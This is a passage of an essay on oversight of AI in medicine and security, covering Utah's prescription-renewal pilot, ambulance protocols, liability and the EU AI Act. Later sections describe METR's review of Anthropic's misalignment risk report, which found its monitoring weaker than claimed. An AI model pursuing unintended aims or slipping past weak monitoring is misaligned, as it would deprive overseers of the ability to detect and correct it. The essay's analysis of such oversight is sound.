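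How often doctors agree with each other also limits how well a system can score. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. That is a good result for the system, but it makes some of the targets look odd. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion must reach more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. Doctronic's disagreement rate would produce about 22. Legion's narrower list of drugs may lead to fewer disputes, but even a perfect system would fail such a test where doctors disagree among themselves.

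The slides describe the system's caution as good, while one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune it to approve more. Both positions are reasonable, but each adjustment changes the treatment threshold, so the earlier agreement figures would no longer describe the system in use.

### What the renewal system cannot see

The reviewing doctors judged each case on the information that the AI had gathered. If a patient did not mention that his kidneys had begun to fail, the AI and the doctor would both approve the renewal, and the pilot's results would count this as agreement. This is another example of the hidden state problem, and adding more reviewers would not help because they would see the same information.

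A dispensing record shows which drugs the patient collected. A full medical record would also show blood tests, blood pressure readings and hospital letters, including any in which a doctor had stopped a drug that still looks active at the pharmacy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) accepts that this additional information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats.

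It still advises against requiring the full record. About 22% of Utah adults have no regular doctor, and a strict rule would exclude many of them. Busy practices often renew prescriptions with little review, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill based on the dispensing record alone. The office recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and that it note the reason if they refuse.

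The memorandum's main argument is that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which kidney tests are relevant by the memorandum's own account, and levothyroxine, which doctors adjust according to thyroid tests. The comparison with pharmacists is also limited, because their emergency refill covers 30 days or the last quantity dispensed, while a series of 90-day renewals gives a slow change much longer to do harm.

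For some riskier drugs, the office proposed rules much like an ambulance checklist. Before each renewal of a blood thinner such as apixaban, the system should ask about unusual bruising, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers and planned operations. Any yes would send the case to a doctor. The patient would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days and have recent laboratory results on file. The laboratory requirement is the most useful because it provides information the patient could not report.

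Doctors had raised many of these concerns. In an April letter to the state, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that each renewal needs a fresh clinical assessment and called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state continued the pilot but set up a joint working group with the board and removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

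The board's argument is strong for drugs whose harm builds up unnoticed, but weak for an antihistamine. Many ordinary renewals also go without the assessment the board describes. But the board had good reason to object that Doctronic began with real patients and used the doctors' review as the test. The eye-screening program had to meet targets set in advance in a trial before clinics could rely on it. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. This is defensible with a doctor approving every early case, provided the state holds back any group of drugs that misses its targets. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first stage.

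### Findings that only look real

Security work lacks most of the features that make eye screening manageable. A model that audits software can return a long list of suspected flaws, each with a plausible explanation. Some of these flaws are real and serious. Octane AI, for example, won $50,000 for finding a severe flaw in an upgrade to Ethereum, the network behind a major cryptocurrency (Mboizi, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*).

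Other reports are wrong, or describe a weakness that no attacker could reach in practice. Nikos Baxevanis, a security engineer at the Ethereum Foundation, took part in an AI-assisted scan of the network's software. He was surprised that most of the work was checking which possible bugs were genuine, rather than finding them. Anthropic has had the same problem on a larger scale, with thousands of suspected flaws awaiting human review.

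A false security finding is hard to spot because the model writes it as fluently as a true one. Software can reject a blurred photograph of an eye, but rejecting a false security finding takes someone who knows how the program behaves, what an attacker could send to it and what else could block an attack. Mboizi concludes that organisations should treat the findings as leads and that they still need experienced professionals to check them.

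Suppose a scan of the water company's own scripts returns 100 findings, of which 20 are real, and the technicians correctly judge four out of five of both the real and the false findings. They would accept 16 real flaws and 16 false ones, and dismiss four real flaws. Half of their repairs would be unnecessary, and each repair carries some risk of breaking a working plant. Repairing everything, the equivalent of referring every doubtful patient, would mean 80 unnecessary changes.

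Claude Security already tries to refute its findings before reporting them. This should raise the share that are real, but the false findings that remain are the ones a technician is most likely to mistake for real ones.

A more reliable check is to attack a copy of the system and see whether the flaw lets the attacker in. Anyone can usually tell whether the attack worked, so a successful one could confirm a security finding, much as a brain scan is used to check a suspected stroke. But the technicians would need a higher level of access to get the AI's help with an attack, and a failed attack proves little, since a better attacker might succeed.

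### Which tasks suit a protocol?

Eye screening works with four hours of training because specialists had already defined the disease, graded the reference pictures and decided what should happen after each result. The staff member only has to take a clear photograph, and the program can check whether it is clear. Utah's prescription renewals share part of this design. Software can check the patient's identity, the drug and the dose, but it relies on the patient's own account of how he feels.

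The task also needs a safe option for doubtful cases. The eye program can refer the patient and Doctronic can pass the case to a doctor, so neither has to be right every time. This works only while doubtful cases are fairly rare and someone is available to take them. The Thai nurses had a safe option but used it so often that it became a burden. An ambulance crew far from a hospital has no equally good fallback, since withholding the drug can be fatal, so the crew needs more skill and stricter testing.

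A protocol can improve only if someone later finds out which decisions were wrong. Hospitals usually learn whether a patient treated by a paramedic was really having a heart attack. But a missed eye disease or an unsuitable renewal may take months to show, which is a reason to keep checking a sample of the cases that nobody questioned.

Penda's clinicians faced a much wider range of problems, and the tool helped them without replacing their training. The Oxford participants had neither training nor a fixed task, and they mostly did not benefit from the chatbots' knowledge. The studies used different tasks and models, so they cannot prove that the protocol explains the difference, but the results are what one would expect if it did.

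By these standards, the technicians at the water company could safely use AI to compare the software versions in their plant with a published list of known flaws. They can read the version numbers off the machines, each comparison has a yes-or-no answer, and they can send doubtful cases to the manufacturer. If the model reports a previously unknown flaw, they should call in a specialist before changing anything.

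## Who writes the protocol, and who answers for harm?

Suppose the water company's technicians, without calling a specialist, repair a flaw that the AI reported and accidentally stop the pumps. The technicians made the change and the company employs them, but the developer supplied the advice and the rules for using the model. Ambulance services have had decades to settle who answers for a mistake like this. The question is easier for them because several separate bodies decide how crews use the drug.

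### Who holds which power in ambulance care

In England, a drug company makes tenecteplase and a government regulator licenses it. Medicines law lets registered paramedics give certain prescription drugs, including tenecteplase, on their own initiative in an emergency. JRCALC writes the national guidelines, including the checklist. Each ambulance trust, a public body within the National Health Service (NHS), decides whether its crews carry the drug, trains them and reviews their cases.

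The manufacturer earns more if crews give more injections, but the decision to loosen the checklist belongs to JRCALC, which gains nothing from extra injections.

The separation is incomplete, because the trust that reviews the cases also employs the crews and looks bad if they perform poorly. In the United States, the medical director's duties depend partly on a contract with the ambulance agency, according to EMRA. Directors may therefore owe their jobs to the agency they have to correct.

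### Who pays when an injection goes wrong?

A patient in England who is harmed by a careless injection would normally sue the ambulance trust. An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work even if its managers did nothing wrong, and a national NHS scheme covers the damages. The trust is also liable for its own failures, such as poor training. If a hospital doctor gave careless advice over the phone, the hospital is liable too, and a court can divide the damages between the two employers. The manufacturer is liable if the drug itself was defective.

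The paramedic seldom pays anything, but she can lose the professional registration she needs to work as a paramedic. She can appeal to the High Court if that happens.

In a negligence case, the court asks whether a responsible body of paramedics would have accepted the paramedic's actions. Following the national checklist is therefore a strong defence, though a court can reject a practice that has no logical basis. A paramedic who phones a doctor is still responsible for what she tells him. In effect, each of them answers for the facts he or she could have found out. If the paramedic forgets to mention an earlier stroke, a doctor who asked the right questions has probably done nothing wrong.

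The patient must also show that the negligence probably caused the harm, which is much harder when a crew wrongly withholds the drug than when it wrongly gives it. Suppose a crew carelessly withholds the drug from a man who qualifies for it, and he dies. On JRCALC's figures, the drug saves about 4 patients in 100. If 12 in 100 die without it and 8 die with it, there is only a one in three chance that it would have saved him. That falls short of "probably", and English courts do not generally compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. But if a crew carelessly injects a man who is not having a heart attack, and he bleeds into the brain an hour later, the drug almost certainly caused the bleed.

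A trust that cared only about damages would therefore make its checklist stricter than it should be under Pauker and Kassirer's formula. Audits that count untreated heart attacks as well as bleeds help correct this bias.

### How good is the oversight?

All this assumes that the supervisors are good at supervising, which researchers have seldom checked. A review of 58 studies found only 5 that measured the quality of oversight.

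The formal requirements for medical directors are also low. EMRA reports that, as of 2022, no American state required them to hold the specialist qualification in ambulance medicine, and only 8% required one in emergency medicine. A study in Maryland in 2000 found that directors were always involved when a crew departed from the protocol, but much less often in evaluating the system as a whole. EMRA cites several studies in which active involvement by doctors improved patient care, though it concedes that there has been little research on how much involvement is best.

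EMRA also warns that crews may avoid a director who appears only when something has gone wrong. AI developers could have the same problem, because many operators will notice the developer's supervision only when it blocks a request.

### When one company holds most of the roles

| Role | Thrombolysis in England | AI model in a developer's access programme |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the product | Drug company | Developer |
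| Allows it onto the market | Medicines regulator | Usually the developer, subject to general law |
| Writes the protocol | JRCALC and the ambulance trust | Developer |
| Reviews cases | Ambulance trust | Developer or the customer's staff |
| Earns from each use | Drug company | Developer |

There is a good case for this concentration. The developer has the test results and training records, and can often compare requests from thousands of customers, so it may notice a new kind of misuse before anyone else. It can also change a classifier or withdraw access within hours, while a committee might not meet for weeks. An outside body would have to get most of its information from the developer.

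The main objection is the developer's conflict of interest. Suppose again that one attack does as much damage as 99 honest uses do good, so the developer should be 99% sure that a user is honest before serving them. If the developer collects a tenth of the benefit in fees but bears only a hundredth of the damage, it breaks even at 0.99/(0.99 + 0.1), or about 91%. It could then profit from serving a group in which one user in 12 was an attacker, although that group would do far more harm than good.

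Making the developer pay for all the damage would overcorrect, because the developer would still collect only a tenth of the benefit. Its break-even point would rise to 99/(99 + 0.1), or 99.9%, and it would turn away many honest users. Fear of scandal also pushes developers towards caution, though how much is hard to estimate.

A company that writes its own safety rules can also change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes since the previous report to two of the company's danger thresholds, one for AI that automates AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, repeats a critic's complaint that the company's revised safety policy dropped its commitments to slow down or stop, whatever competitors did, if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,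 replied that the changes gave the company flexibility it needed. He also listed decisions that had cost the company money, including strict limits on biology.

JRCALC also changed its limits as evidence came in, so revising a rule is not a sign of bad faith. But JRCALC had no drug to sell, so outsiders had less reason to question its motives.

The other objection is that operators have nobody independent to appeal to, whereas a paramedic can appeal to the High Court. If the water company loses access by mistake, it can only complain to the developer or look for another supplier.

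### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Both have legal duties if the system is "high-risk", a category that includes AI for emergency patient triage and AI used as a safety component in a water supply.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
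| Instructions | Explain what the system is for, how accurate it is and what its known risks are | Follow the instructions |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
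| Monitoring | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | Watch the system, and suspend its use if it seems to present a serious risk |
| Serious incidents | Report them to the authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner for the gravest | Tell the provider immediately, then the authorities |

This looks much like an ambulance protocol that is subject to audit. The provider still writes the instructions, but an authority can demand to see its documents and fine it. For most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own compliance before selling the system, so the first outside check may come only after something has gone wrong.

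The Act requires logs of events, which need not include every prompt, so they are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 30-day store of conversations. Even six months might be too short a time to keep records, since Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August.

The Act would probably not treat the technicians' security scans as high-risk, because its preamble excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. But if the company put a general-purpose model in charge of safety-critical valves, it would be using the model for a new, high-risk purpose, and the Act would treat the company as the provider, with all of a provider's duties. A small operator could take on these duties without realising it.

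None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026 through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline from its research service, gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as water supply and emergency triage | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
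| AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. These rules require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents.

The European Parliament's press release on the June vote, *AI Act* (2026), presents the amendments as a simplification that keeps the law's main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls them "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only bought itself time. But the delay has a practical reason, because the technical standards for how companies should comply are mostly unfinished.

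### Who compensates the victims?

The AI Act provides for fines but gives victims no right to damages. They have to rely on each country's negligence law and on a new EU directive on product liability, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Because developers replace their models often, the directive should soon apply to most models in use.

The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective AI system can claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence. If the technical evidence is too complex for the victim to prove a defect or its role in the harm, a court may presume either one, provided it looks likely. The manufacturer is also liable for defects in later updates that it controls, and cannot use a contract to escape liability to the victim.

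Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the water company could not use it to recover the cost of a broken pump. It would have to rely on its contract with the developer or on national law. A resident who fell ill from untreated water could claim, but would have to show that the AI was less safe than people were entitled to expect. That would be difficult if the model had done what an attacker with a stolen login asked. The developer might also argue that the attacker could have done the same damage with a downloaded model.

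The resident could sue the water company instead, but would usually have to prove that the company was careless. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to make such claims easier when AI is involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Utah suspends its own rules

The Associated Press reports that state and federal laws do not technically allow an AI program to handle prescriptions, so Utah's pilots needed an exemption. The state's AI office signs a temporary agreement with each company, promising not to enforce particular state rules. In return, the company accepts conditions such as the approved drug list and the staged checks by doctors.

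State rules still apply unless the agreement expressly waives them, so waiving the prescribing rules should not by itself prevent a patient from suing over a careless renewal. Utah also cannot waive federal law, so the pilots depend on the Food and Drug Administration's apparent decision not to intervene, which the agency could reverse.

Utah's arrangement divides power more than the developers' access programmes do, because a company needs the state's consent to add a drug or skip a stage. But the office has to both encourage new uses of AI and limit them, and the medical licensing board, which had the clinical knowledge, learned of the first agreement only after the system was live. An ambulance service would have much the same problem if it let its innovation department write the thrombolysis protocol and told its doctors later.

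### Outsiders check the supervisor

If the developer acts as medical director, somebody should check its judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has begun to do this at Anthropic. The company's August risk report argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that nobody intended. The report includes a review of this argument by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so its review is not independent.

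In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Anthropic's comments led to minor changes that did not alter the conclusions.

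Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

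The reviewers are like an inspector who agrees that an ambulance service has harmed few patients, but thinks this is because its drug is weak. That is reassuring only until the service gets a stronger drug, and Anthropic released a more capable model within three weeks of the review.

METR's access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in mid-October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish. It can still require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, but METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

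The first results came in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had been more critical, judging that the previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject.

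A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

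Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. METR has only about 35 employees, some of whom have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it accepts free use of the companies' models for research. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges objects that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

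Gyges goes too far in treating METR as mere cover for Anthropic, since METR has published several findings that must have been unwelcome to the company. But the point about dismissal is sound. It also matters more than who pays, because Britain's medicines regulator gets much of its income from drug companies' fees, and those companies still have to accept its decisions.

METR's reviews also don't cover most of the protocol for customers. The August report treats catastrophic harm from misaligned models as less likely when customers use them than when Anthropic does, so much of its argument concerns the company's own use. Nobody at METR decides whether a water company should get access, or hears its complaint if Anthropic refuses.

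### Could someone else write the protocol?

An independent body could do for AI access what JRCALC does for thrombolysis. It would have no sales to protect, could set the same conditions for every developer, and could hear appeals from operators that a developer had refused.

Such a body would probably be slow. The EU asked its standards organisations in 2023 to write the technical standards for high-risk AI, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Developers released and replaced several generations of models in that time, so a protocol tied to one model could be obsolete before the body approved it.

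The work could be divided by how quickly each decision has to be made. The outside body could decide what evidence an applicant must show, how long records must be kept, and how appeals work. These rules don't need to change with each model. The developer would still set its classifiers and cut off a suspected attacker at once, subject to later review. Health care already works roughly this way. An ambulance service can take a paramedic off duty the same day, while a separate regulator decides whether she keeps her registration.

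The developer would still hold most of the evidence. An outside body that saw only what Anthropic chose to publish would have missed the examples that changed METR's view of the company's monitoring. The outside body would therefore need a legal right to see the developer's records, and the developer should not be able to revoke that right.

Independence could also make the rules too strict. The public would blame a committee for an attack by someone it had approved, but would rarely hear that a small utility had missed a flaw because the committee refused it access. Castle and colleagues could show the downside of the ambulance checklist only because they examined the hospital records of patients it would have excluded. A committee for AI access would need similar records of the honest applicants it refused and what happened to them.
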